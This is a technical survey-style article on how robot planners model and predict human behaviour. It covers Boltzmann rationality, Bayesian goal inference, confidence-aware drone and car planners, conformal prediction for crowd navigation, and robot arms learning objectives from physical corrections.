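# Fixed and feedback-updated models of human behaviour in robot planning

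## How a robot models a person, and what it can hold fixed

In robotics, a human model is the part of a planner that predicts what a nearby person will do next. Drones that fly indoors, arms that hand objects to people and cars that share a road with human drivers all need one, because a path that is clear now may have a person standing in it two seconds later. If the model leaves out something the person might do, the robot can plan a path into them, but a model that allows for everything a person could physically do may leave the robot with no acceptable path, so that it stands still.

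Human models differ in how much designers decide beforehand and how much of the model the person's behaviour can change once the robot is running. In a fixed model, designers set the possible goals and response rules before use, and observations can change only the values within that structure. In a feedback-updated model, the robot also uses the person's actions to test the model itself, or its planner accounts for how the person will respond to the robot and what information those responses will provide.

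### The planning loop

Most planners of this kind repeat a short cycle. The robot measures its own position and the person's, and the human model predicts where the person will go over the next few seconds. An optimiser then searches for a robot trajectory over the same period that makes good progress while keeping the chance of a collision acceptably low. The robot executes only the first step of that trajectory before it measures and plans again, as in the textbook account of *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Control engineers call this receding-horizon control, or model predictive control.

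Each plan is a fixed sequence of movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that replanning repeatedly still provides feedback, because each new plan starts from the latest measured state. The robot can therefore correct for a gust of wind, a slipping wheel or a person who is not where the last plan predicted. But this corrects only positions and doesn't update the human model. If the model assumes that people walk in straight lines at constant speed, and the person is walking in a circle, every new plan will start from the correct positions but still predict that the person will walk in a straight line.

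Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorts human models into four kinds. Robust models cover everything the person could do, or the worst case. Physics-based models apply a simple rule of motion, such as constant velocity. Pattern-based models learn from recordings of past behaviour, often with neural networks. Planning-based models assume the person is pursuing an objective and predict the actions that would serve it. Any of the four can be wrong about a particular person. Planning-based models represent the person's goal explicitly, which makes it easy to see what the designers fixed and what observation can change.

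### The Boltzmann model

Nobody walks to a door along a perfect line, so a planning-based model needs some tolerance for imperfect choices. The usual device is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(state, action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(state, a, goal))

The sum runs over every action *a* open to the person. Q is the value of an action, meaning how well the person can do overall after starting with it. For someone walking across a room, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) sets Q to minus the length of the step, minus the straight-line distance then left to the goal. If the goal is three metres ahead, a one-metre step towards it has value −1 − 2 = −3, and a one-metre step backwards has value −1 − 4 = −5.

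The coefficient β sets how much that difference of two matters. The forward step is exp(2β) times as likely as the backward one, which is about 7 times at β = 1 and about 400 times at β = 3. At β = 0 the two steps are equally likely and the model describes someone moving at random, while as β grows without limit it describes someone who always takes the best action. Many authors therefore call β a rationality coefficient.

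The model comes from econometrics and mathematical psychology, where it is a special case of a choice rule proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Roboticists have applied it to mobile robots, cars and robot arms. A known weakness, described in *LESS is More* (2020), is that the probability of any one path depends heavily on which alternatives the designer lists. With two equally good routes around a table, left and right, the model gives each a probability of 50%. If the designer lists the right-hand route twice, as two paths a few centimetres apart, each of the three entries gets 33%, so the predicted chance of going left drops even though nothing about the person has changed.

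### Inferring a goal, and a case where the inference fails

The formula predicts actions from a goal. Bayes' rule runs it the other way, from observed actions to probable goals:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | state, goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the probability the planner gave that goal before the step, and the result replaces it in the next update. A goal's likelihood is the probability that the Boltzmann model assigns to the observed step under that goal. With two candidate goals, it is simplest to track the odds and multiply them by the ratio of the two likelihoods after each observation.

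In an example office, a robot's planner has two possible goals for a person, a door (A) and a desk (B), and starts with even odds. The person takes three steps towards the door, each with likelihood 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. Each step triples the odds in favour of the door, so they reach 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. This is a reasonable estimate given the person's steps.

Then the person turns towards a windowsill to look for a phone. The next steps have likelihood 0.01 under both A and B, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay at 27 to 1 however long this goes on. The planner keeps predicting with 96% probability that the person will walk to the door, and it may send the robot through the space the person is about to enter.

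Before each of the person's first three steps, the two goals taken together gave the coming step a probability of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.56, but they gave the fourth step only 0.01. That low probability was evidence that something was wrong. If the person had nine options at each moment (eight directions and standing still), a model of purely random movement would have given the fourth step a probability of 0.11, eleven times as high. Bayes' rule divides by the combined probability of the step to make the probabilities of A and B sum to one, so the prediction doesn't reflect how low it was.

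The set of goals, preferences or strategies that a robot can consider is its hypothesis space. Misspecification means that the truth about the person lies outside that space, as the windowsill does here. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) write in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the standard methods estimate which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. Keeping a full probability distribution instead of a single best guess doesn't help, because all the probability is still assigned to hypotheses within the space.

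Adding hypotheses to the list helps only up to a point. Some behaviour, such as pacing during a phone call, is hard to describe as a destination, and Bobu and colleagues warn that a hypothesis space that keeps growing to match new data can overfit to the last few observations. Misspecification can also be hard to detect. If the phone had been on a shelf just beside the door, every step towards it would have looked like a slightly careless walk to A. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot can mistake a missing hypothesis for ordinary noise in this way, and that a richer hypothesis space makes this more likely, since some hypothesis will nearly always fit a short stretch of behaviour. Only more input, and more varied input, would expose the mistake.

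### Three senses of feedback

The inference in the office is a passive update: the planner revises values inside the model after observing the person, without planning for what it will learn or checking whether the model fits. Passive updates can improve performance considerably. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, summarises an online experiment in which 234 participants and a robot avatar divided up a set of targets to visit as quickly as possible. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept to the plan it had computed at the start. The most successful version inferred which target the person was heading for and replanned before they arrived. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes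 the inference method, which applies Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann likelihood based on the distance to each target.

All three versions used a fixed model. The second replanned constantly but always assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan. The third changed its estimate of the next target, but nothing the participant did could add a target to the list or weaken the assumption that people move nearly efficiently. That restriction matters little in a game with every target on the screen, but it can matter more in an office.

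What would count as more than a passive update? Researchers have three different things in mind when they speak of feedback from a person.

A planner can use the person's action to test the model. It considers how probable each hypothesis made the action, as well as the odds between hypotheses, so a run of badly predicted steps lowers its confidence in all of them. One way to do this is to infer the parameter β from the person's behaviour and treat it as model confidence, a measure of how well the model explains the person.

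A person's action can also be a response to the robot, as when a driver brakes because a car has begun to merge. A response model predicts the person's action as a function of the robot's, so the planner has a separate forecast for each trajectory it considers. In the words of *CARE* (2026), "different contemplated robot actions may correspond to different human futures." *SM2ITH* (D'Orazio, Samavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a response model for robots with an arm on a moving base. Its planner assumes that each person reacts to the robot's motion by solving a small collision-avoidance problem, and it computes the robot's trajectory and those reactions together. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planners with and without a response model. The simpler planner assumes that the other car roughly keeps its present controls whatever the robot does,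 while the interactive planner uses a model in which that car reacts.

Finally, a robot can hold its information fixed while it plans. A planner that merely replans uses new observations when they arrive, but it judges each candidate plan as if none were coming. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives an example without a person. A short route leads to two passages, one of which is blocked, and the robot will see which one only after entering. If each passage is equally likely to be blocked, "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half the time, so a planner that compares fixed sequences may prefer a long detour. "Enter, look, then take the open passage" always works, but the planner can find it only if a plan may contain a choice that depends on a later observation.

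A robot planning around people often doesn't know what someone has decided to do. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car approaching an intersection where another car may yield or turn across its path. The planner computes one shared opening stretch with two continuations, one that proceeds and one that stops. The continuations may separate only when the car can tell the two cases apart from its observations, because separating earlier would require knowledge it doesn't yet have. Some planners also choose actions partly for what they will reveal about the person, which control theorists call dual control.

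A planner can have any one of these without the others. Fisac and colleagues test their model against each step a pedestrian takes, but assume that the pedestrian does not react to the robot. Dragan describes a car that uses driver preferences learned beforehand to predict how a driver will respond to a merge, without checking whether those preferences match this driver's. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, plan around what the robot has yet to learn, but the set of driver types it might discover comes from the designer or from earlier data.

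### Names in the literature

Researchers use several names for the same distinction, and often use the same name for different distinctions. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, by Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, adds another pair of terms to those already introduced by separating static from dynamic human models.

| Terms | Used by | What the terms separate | Sense of feedback |
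|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-aware | Bajcsy | Whether the planner infers how far to trust its model | Test of the model |
| Open-loop and closed-loop prediction | D'Orazio and colleagues | Whether the forecast of the person depends on the robot's plan | Response |
| Non-reactive and reactive branches | *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* | The same | Response |
| Passive and active contingency planning | Zheng and colleagues | The same | Response |
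| Static and dynamic models | Sagheb and colleagues | Whether the person's way of responding can itself change over time | Response, over repeated meetings |
| Open-loop and closed-loop planning | *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* | Whether later actions depend on later observations | Future information |
| Passive and active inference | Dragan | Whether the robot acts in order to learn | Future information |

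"Closed-loop" causes the most confusion because it also has a meaning in ordinary control engineering, where any robot that measures and corrects runs in closed loop. A robot can therefore have closed-loop control but open-loop prediction of people. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "closed-loop prediction" only for planners that take future feedback into account, which is not what D'Orazio and colleagues mean by the phrase. "Static" can mislead too. What Sagheb and colleagues call a static model may predict that a driver will brake for a merging car, and may even track whether the driver is currently defensive or aggressive. It is static because the pattern of response stays the same from one meeting to the next.

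### What a planner may hold fixed

A planner that held nothing fixed would have to treat the encounter as a full game between two players, each with objectives the other can't see. Dragan gives three reasons against this: the computation is intractable; the game has many equilibria when the objectives differ, and the planner has no way to determine which one the person has in mind; and people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. A few seconds of watching a stranger also provides too little data to estimate many new parameters. Designers therefore have to fix something, and they have at least five candidates.

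- The person's goal. The planner assumes one objective and keeps it. Dragan's simplest model gives the person the same objective as the robot, which amounts to treating the person as extra joints that the robot can move.

- The list of goals. Bayes' rule can shift probability from the desk to the door, but it cannot add the windowsill. The same holds for a list of driving styles, or for a set of features that a person's preferences may depend on.

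- Confidence in the model. Designers usually choose one value of β and leave it. A high value keeps the predictions narrow even after the person has done something very unlikely, and a low value keeps them wide even while the person walks straight to a known goal.

- The response rule. Constant velocity is a rule under which the robot has no effect. Another common rule is the best response, in which the person takes the robot's plan as given and does whatever serves their own objective. Either way, the rule stays in force whether or not this person follows it.

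- The way the response rule changes with experience. A driver who gives way to a merging robot car today may have learned by next month to close the gap.

Sagheb and colleagues write the last two items as separate layers of one model:

human action = π(state, *z*)

next *z* = g_s(state, robot action, human action, *z*, φ)

next φ = g_l(state, robot action, human action, φ)

Here *z* is the latent strategy, an unobserved variable for how the person is currently behaving, such as defensively or aggressively. The function g_s describes how that strategy changes in response to the robot, and φ stands for the rules that govern the change, for example "slow down if the robot merges, otherwise accelerate". The function g_l lets those rules change too. On this account, earlier planners stop at the middle line and treat φ as a constant. Adding the bottom line relaxes that assumption, but the planner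 then needs a set of possible values for φ and some model of how people move between them. A person who adapts in a way that set doesn't include is again outside the hypothesis space, now at the level of the rules.

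## A small drone flying around a walking person

The robot's confidence in its model of a person is probably the easiest thing to update from feedback rather than hold fixed. It is a single number, and a couple of seconds of watching a stranger can be enough to show that the robot's predictions have been poor. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues built a planner around this idea for a small quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that has to cross a room where someone is walking.

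The room is 3.66 metres square. The planner moves the drone at up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction, while the person either stands still or walks at about 1 metre per second. The drone is too slow to dodge once a walking person is close, so it depends on its forecast of the person's movement. A collision occurs when the drone is inside a 0.3-metre square centred on the person, at any height. Fisac and colleagues make the drone alone responsible for avoiding collisions.

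### Inferring β from each step

Instead of a single β, Fisac and colleagues keep a probability for each of about ten values, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and revise those probabilities after every observed action:

P(β | action) ∝ P(action | state, goal, β) × P(β)

The planner updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule, as in the office example, where the belief was about the goal. High values of β become more probable when the person takes the actions that score best under the model, and low values become more probable when the person does something else. The belief about β therefore serves as a running measure of confidence in the model.

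Suppose that three actions have values 0, −1 and −2, and that the planner considers only two values of β.

| Value of the action | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0.367 |
| −1 | 0.117 | 0.332 |
| −2 | 0.016 | 0.301 |

When the person takes the middle action, which is 2.8 times as likely at β = 0.1 as at β = 2, the planner's belief in β = 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 0.74. A second middle action raises it to 0.89 and a third to 0.96. With the belief at 0.5, the planner's forecast gives the best action a probability of 62% and the worst 16%. After three middle actions, these become 39% and 29%, so the planner has to allow for almost any action.

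The planner regains confidence in the same way. Each best action shifts the odds by a factor of 2.4 towards β = 2, so four of them bring the belief in the low value back below one half. But after a long record of predictable behaviour, a planner using Bayes' rule alone is slow to lose confidence. After 30 best actions in a row, it would need 25 middle actions to bring the odds back to even. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by treating β as able to drift. Between observations, the planner moves its belief slightly towards an even spread over all the values, which reduces the weight of old evidence. If the planner in the example gives the even spread a 10% weight each time, three middle actions are enough to make the low value more probable, however many best actions came before.

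When the planner doesn't know the goal either, it can update both together:

P(β, goal | action) ∝ P(action | state, goal, β) × P(β, goal)

In the office example, when only the goals were updated, the planner still gave the door a probability of 96% while the person walked to the windowsill. A joint update can add the hypothesis β = 0, under which each of those steps has a probability of 0.11 instead of 0.01. If this hypothesis has a probability of just 1% when the person turns, one step towards the windowsill raises it to 10%, two steps to 55% and three to 93%. The planner then stops relying on the door, although the joint update doesn't identify the windowsill as the goal.

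A joint update is practical only when the goals form a short list. For other quantities, Fisac and colleagues keep a running estimate, such as an average of the person's recent walking speed, and update β as if that estimate were correct. They also suggest re-estimating everything else when β falls. Researchers have since applied inferred confidence to a person's preferences and to drivers who respond to the robot, but the drone uses it only to decide how widely to spread the forecast.

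### From a belief about β to a flight path

To forecast where the person will be, the planner starts from their present position and uses the Boltzmann model to assign probabilities to their next positions. It repeats the calculation from each of those positions for every later step, weighting the values of β by its current belief. When confidence is high, the predictions form a narrow band towards the goal, and when it is low, they spread in every direction. Bajcsy plots both against the reachable set, which is everywhere the person could physically get to in that time. Both predictions stay inside this set, so the planner becomes more cautious as confidence falls, but never more cautious than a worst-case planner.

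The drone's own position is uncertain too, since a real quadcopter can't follow a simple planned path exactly. Fisac and colleagues use FaSTrack, a method that computes in advance the farthest the drone can stray from its plan, which gives a box around each planned position. The planner enlarges the collision square by the size of this box, adds up the probability that the person will be inside the enlarged rectangle, and discards the position if the total exceeds 1%. The safety claim therefore combines a worst-case bound on the drone's error with an estimate of where the person will probably be, and that estimate is only as accurate as the human model.

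The planner applies the 1% limit to each moment separately and takes the risk of the riskiest moment as the risk of the whole path, which is optimistic. A path with ten moments at 0.7% each counts as 0.7%, although the total would be 6.8% if the moments were independent. The true figure lies in between because a person's positions at successive moments are closely related. Fisac and colleagues accept this underestimate because the drone keeps replanning and can drop a plan when its estimated risk grows.

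### Replaying 48 walks

Infrared cameras recorded sixteen people walking in three settings, for a total of 48 trajectories. Fisac and colleagues then simulated a drone flying to a target while each recorded walk played back. They compared three versions of the planner, with β fixed at 0.05, fixed at 10, or inferred.

In the first setting, the person walked straight to a destination on the planner's list of goals. In the second, the person detoured around a coffee spill that the planner's model could not represent. In the third, the person walked in a triangle, first to two goals on the list and then back to the start, which was not on it.

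| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | All three versions similar | All three similar |
| Unmodelled spill | Inferred β kept further away than either fixed value | Inferred β faster than either |
| Unmodelled goal | All three similar | Inferred β several seconds faster than either |

When the model was complete, inferring β brought no benefit but did no harm. The result was strongest in the spill setting, where the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner. In the third setting, the only gain was that the drone arrived sooner.

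The drone with β fixed at 10 flew too close to someone walking around a spill because its model kept predicting that they would go straight. The reason the drone with β fixed at 0.05 also came closer is less obvious, but it may be the 1% limit. A person who is equally likely to be anywhere in this room has only a 0.7% chance of being inside any given 0.3-metre square, so before the tracking box enlarges the square, every position in the room would pass the test. A forecast that spreads the probability too thinly can therefore lead a planner with a fixed threshold to accept riskier paths, and the same could happen with an inferred β that stayed near the bottom of its range.

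The two fixed values of β are extremes, so the comparison doesn't show how much inferring β would gain over a moderate fixed value chosen with some care. A larger limitation is that the walks are replayed, so people can't slow down, flinch or step aside in response to the drone. The planner also assumes that people don't react, so the test can't show what happens when that assumption is false.

Fisac and colleagues argue that a person who avoids the drone only adds to safety. That is reasonable for someone who stops, but less so for someone who sidesteps into the drone's new path. A sidestep also makes little progress towards the person's goal, so β would fall and the planner would treat the person as unpredictable when they were making room for the drone.

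### On a road and in a crowded room

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, attach the same parameter, β, to a neural network that forecasts how a driver will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a normal distribution, and the planner divides its variance by β, which can range from 1 down to 0.03. At 0.03, the standard deviation is nearly six times the network's own. Whenever β changed, recomputing everywhere the other car could reach would take too long, so they train a second network beforehand to predict this for any range of steering and acceleration.

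In one test on recorded traffic, an autonomous car approaches an intersection at 21 metres per second while another driver starts a U-turn from the far right lane. The forecasting network predicts that the driver will stay put or move slowly. When the car infers how much confidence to place in the forecasts, it detects a possible collision 52 metres before the stop line and brakes comfortably. Without this inference, it detects the collision only 10 metres before the line and crashes despite braking as hard as it can. As the turn continues, the network's forecasts improve and β recovers. The test shows that the method can work with a learned predictor, but Nakamura and Bansal chose their two scenarios because the predictor was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lower limit of β by hand until the car was safe in both.

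Forecasting is harder with more people. Bajcsy describes a demonstration with two drones and two people in which the human model did not account for people affecting each other. When the two people stepped around each other, the forecasts spread out, and one drone waited until they had passed.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, applied the joint update over β and goals to a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. They simulated 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor instead of calculating a probability for every position. For each future, they drew a β and a goal from the current belief, then a sequence of actions from the Boltzmann model. The prediction ran about 125 times a second for one person. For five people with 21 possible goals,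 it ran 11 times a second, slightly faster than the robot replanned.

The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second among the five people. At first, the forecasts for several people filled most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues responded by removing fast movements from the options of anyone who was standing still, which presumably makes the forecast too narrow when that person sets off. They also saw near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They noticed that people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot, which no value of β can represent.

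### How long detection takes

Inferred confidence helps only after the person has done something surprising, usually several times. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) work out how long that can take. They treat the learning algorithm as a dynamical system, one whose state changes under a sequence of inputs, as a car's position changes with steering. The state is the person's position together with the robot's belief, and the inputs are the person's actions. Bayes' rule determines how the belief changes after each action.

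The time needed to become 90% sure of something is then the time this system takes to reach the region where the belief is at least 0.9. Standard optimal control methods can compute this time by working backwards from that region. The result is the best-case learning time if the person chooses the most revealing actions, and the worst-case time if they choose the least revealing ones.

In the three-action example, belief in the low β can reach 90% after one observation if the person takes the worst action, which is 19 times as likely at β = 0.1 as at β = 2. It takes three observations if the person takes the middle action each time. If the person happens to keep taking the best action, the observations never show that the model is wrong.

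Bajcsy and colleagues applied the analysis to a map of a bookstore. The model assumed that the person was heading for the door, and the robot had to learn that β was 0 rather than 1, starting from even odds. In the best case, this took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person stood. The robot made an observation every 0.45 seconds, so it needed two to six observations. In that time, someone walking at 0.6 metres per second covers between half a metre and 1.6 metres.

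Detection was quickest in the open space near the door, where a person can walk directly away from it. It was slowest in a cramped corner, where every step that avoids the furniture could lead to the door or to somewhere else. A strong initial belief in the model also delayed detection. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in confined spaces, and that it must replan faster than the best-case detection time to react soon enough. Detection will usually take longer than that with real people, since they aren't trying to be informative.

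Regaining confidence can be slower than losing it. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that is initially 90% sure that a person is moving at random, when the person is actually walking almost straight ahead. The robot takes 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the truth if the person walks perfectly straight, and 11.2 seconds if they keep veering by 15 degrees, the least informative direction the analysis allows for someone walking roughly straight.

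A contingency planner can also use the worst-case time to determine how long to keep to the shared opening stretch before branching into separate continuations. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an autonomous car turning left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The simulated driver behaved as ambiguously as possible, but could take only actions with a probability of at least 0.27 under the driver's true goal. Without such a limit, a driver could hide the goal indefinitely.

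They then compared three planners: one that guarded against both goals throughout, one that branched after a hand-picked 0.33 seconds, and one that branched at the worst-case learning time. Branching at 0.33 seconds led to collisions when the car began with even odds or with the wrong belief. Branching at the worst-case time kept an average gap of about 0.55 metres whatever the initial belief, compared with 0.73 metres for the planner that always guarded against both goals. With even odds, it also finished an average of 3.4 metres from its goal, compared with 6.9 metres for the always-guarded planner. Results varied a lot between runs, so these averages don't show that every run was safe.

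### Trusting the model only to rule actions out

A planner can also rely less on the human model from the start, instead of waiting to detect errors in it. Bansal and colleagues use the model only to divide actions into likely and unlikely ones. At each future step, the planner drops every action whose probability under its current belief is below a threshold δ, treats the rest as equally possible, and computes every position the person could reach. The calculation also accounts for how the belief would change along each path, so an action that is unlikely now may be included later.

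Bansal and colleagues give the example of a person walking to a point midway between two modelled goals. Walking straight ahead is fairly likely at each moment, because it is only slightly off the direction of either goal. But Bayesian prediction multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. If each step has a probability of 0.15, five in a row have a probability below 0.0001, and the planner may treat the positions straight ahead as safe. With a threshold of 0.1, each of these steps would count as possible regardless of earlier steps, so the set of possible positions would include those straight ahead. In simulation, a robot using the Bayesian forecast collided with the person, while a robot using this set went around the person safely. Bansal and colleagues repeated the demonstration with a wheeled robot and a real person.

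The resulting set is much smaller than the set of all positions the person could physically reach. Bajcsy notes that in a similar scenario, full worst-case prediction forced the robot to leave the room. The smaller set is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach by actions with a real probability of at least δ, provided that those actions also have a probability of at least δ under the robot's belief. The model can be wrong about the exact probabilities as long as this condition holds.

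The person looking for a phone would break that condition, since any threshold above 0.01 would exclude their real path. Inferred confidence would detect this behaviour after two or three steps, while the robust set would miss it for as long as the belief was limited to those two goals. But the robust set covers mild surprises from the first step, before any observation has lowered β. The two methods therefore seem to protect against different errors. The choice of δ matters as much as the choice of a fixed β, because the set becomes too small to be safe if δ is too high and approaches the worst case if δ is very low.

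### Regions calibrated on past errors

Much of the recent work on pedestrians sets the size of the prediction region without any theory of why people move as they do. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that takes any predictor and measures how wrong it has been. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which concerns a robot that balances on a ball, gives the basic recipe. Record the distance between the predicted and actual positions in n past cases, sort the n errors from smallest to largest, and use as a radius the error whose rank is

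⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.1, the radius is the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.4 metres, a circle of 0.4 metres around the next predicted position will contain the person with a probability of at least 90%.

The guarantee holds even for a bad predictor, which gets a large radius. It requires exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new case could have been any one of the recorded ones. It also covers only one future moment at a time. To cover all 12 steps of a forecast with 90% probability, the simplest method allows each step a miss rate of 0.83%, which requires at least 119 recorded errors and produces larger circles.

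In a fixed model, designers calibrate the radius of the predicted region once. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it while the robot moves. When the time a forecast was made for arrives, the planner checks whether the people were inside the predicted region. If the target is one miss in ten and the adjustment step is 10 centimetres, a miss widens the radius by 9 centimetres and a hit narrows it by 1, so the radius settles where about one forecast in ten misses. A second term widens it further when the miss rate has been above target. Each forecast distance has its own radius, because the planner can check a 12-step forecast only 12 steps later.

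Like an inferred β, this radius changes with the predictor's accuracy, so the human model is feedback-updated. But the radius is less specific to the person the planner failed to predict. Guo and colleagues combine the errors for everyone in view into a single score and apply the resulting radius to each person, so one erratic walker enlarges the margin around everyone.

Large regions can leave the robot with no acceptable path, so the planner first computes a path that may enter the regions at a penalty, then checks that path against the regions. If the path fails, the planner tests a small set of alternatives, such as slowing or turning while braking. If those fail too, the robot brakes and records that it had no certified action.

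Guo and colleagues ran simulations with 4, 8 and 12 pedestrians, with ten runs in each configuration. Their robot reached its goal in at least 80% of the runs and collided in at most 10%. An older adaptive conformal planner rarely collided but was often too slow. With eight people walking against the robot, the older planner took 102 seconds and never finished within the time limit, while the new planner took 39 seconds. The older planner was slow because its regions repeatedly grew without limit when prediction errors changed.

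In a separate comparison with eight people moving in all directions, changing only the calibration method raised the success rate from 20% to 100%. The collision rate was 20% with the new method and 10% with the old one. If each figure again comes from ten runs, that is a difference of one run, which is little evidence of which method is safer. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot. They acknowledge that the calibration ignores errors in sensing people's positions.

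### Calibration when people react

Exchangeability fails when people respond to the robot. Errors recorded while a car crept towards a crossing don't represent the errors for pedestrians who see it accelerate. Recalibrating changes the radius, which changes the car's plan, which changes what pedestrians do. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift and notes that most planners that use conformal prediction assume nearby people don't interact with the robot.

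*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, and gives the car a predictor that leaves out this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the predicted region in 90% of runs. With a radius of about 0.54 metres, calibrated on pedestrians who didn't react, the pedestrian stayed inside in almost no runs. Recalibrating after each batch of 1,000 runs also missed the target at first, and met it only once the plan had stopped changing. The stated guarantee therefore no longer held, although leaving the region is not the same as being hit, and these pedestrians were stepping away from the car.

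Before the car changes its plan, their remedy bounds how far the pedestrian's path could shift in response and enlarges the radius by that amount. In the simulation the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed on target. The guarantee now depends on two other assumptions, that the designers start with a radius that is already safe and that a small change in the car's plan changes the pedestrian's path by only a limited amount. A pedestrian who crosses if the car is slightly slower and waits if it is slightly faster would strain the second assumption. The method also fixes each plan for a whole run and learns between runs, so it doesn't adapt to one unusual pedestrian during an encounter.

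Another approach is to calibrate on simulated reactions. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes a planner that proposes a path, simulates how people would move if the robot followed it, calibrates the radius on those simulations, and then plans again. This avoids relying on recordings of how people move around each other, which may differ from how they move around a robot. But the radius is only as accurate as the simulated reactions, so the simulator needs the response rule that conformal prediction seemed to make unnecessary.

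The running adjustment that Guo and colleagues use requires no assumption about how people react to the robot, because it counts every miss regardless of cause. It guarantees that, over a long enough period, the share of moments when the robot is too close to someone stays below the target plus the share of moments when the robot had lost track of a person or had no certified action. Because this is a long-run average, a robot could meet a 10% target over a day even if most of its misses happened during the few close passes when people were reacting to it.

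## A robot arm corrected by hand

In the drone's planner, a low β meant that the forecast of where a person would walk deserved little trust. The same parameter is useful when a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table and someone sitting nearby pushes the arm. The arm's planner has to work out what the person wants the arm to do. For each objective the person might have, its human model gives the probability of each possible push.

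The arm can treat a person's push as a disturbance, or use it to choose among the objectives its designers listed. Before learning from the push, the arm can also check whether any of those objectives explains it.

### Absorbing the push

The most common controller for arms that people touch is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path:

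motor torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

The arm yields when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. This is safe and needs no model of the human. But Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that the planned path was the best one for some objective, so an arm that always returns to it keeps that objective fixed. Someone who wants the arm to carry a cup lower has to press down for the whole trip, and again on the next one.

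### Learning which objective the person wants

Losey and colleagues assume instead that people usually push an arm because it is doing something wrong. They describe the person's objective as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a path such as its length, its height above the table or its distance from a laptop. Written as a cost to minimise, this is:

cost(path) = θ₁ × feature₁(path) + θ₂ × feature₂(path) + …

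The designers supply the features, and the robot has to find their weights, θ. Ideally, it would keep a probability for every combination of weights and account for future pushes when planning. That calculation is far too slow for an arm with seven joints that must respond while someone is holding it, so the robot keeps a single best estimate and revises it after each push.

It first works out what path the person seems to want. The push acts at one moment, but a person who presses down on the arm presumably wants the nearby parts of the path lower as well. The planner therefore spreads the push along the path:

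intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. Suppose the path has five points between a fixed start and a fixed end, each 30 centimetres above the table, and the person presses down on the arm at the middle point. With the matrix that Losey and colleagues use, a push that lowers the middle point by 6 centimetres lowers the points on either side by 4 centimetres and the outer two by 2.

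The planner then compares the features of the two paths and moves the weights by the difference:

new θ = θ − α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

In the example, the heights add up to 1.50 metres on the planned path and 1.32 metres on the intended one, a difference of −0.18. If the learning rate α is 2 and the penalty on height starts at zero, the penalty rises to 0.36. The planner then computes the best path for the new weights, and the arm follows it instead of the old one.

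Because the planner changes the weights as well as the path, a correction also affects parts of the path the person hasn't corrected. In one illustration, a person pushes a robot away from an obstacle, and the new path also stays further from a second obstacle ahead. In a simulated task where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop, the learning robot followed the desired path by itself after four corrections. A robot that adopted each deformed path without learning any weights needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

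But people can't push a seven-joint arm precisely, and someone pressing it down may also tilt the cup. The update above would then change the weight on tilt too, and the person would have to undo it. Losey and colleagues suggest changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. They simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and during 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The rule also treats each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead presents a method that learns from several connected corrections together.

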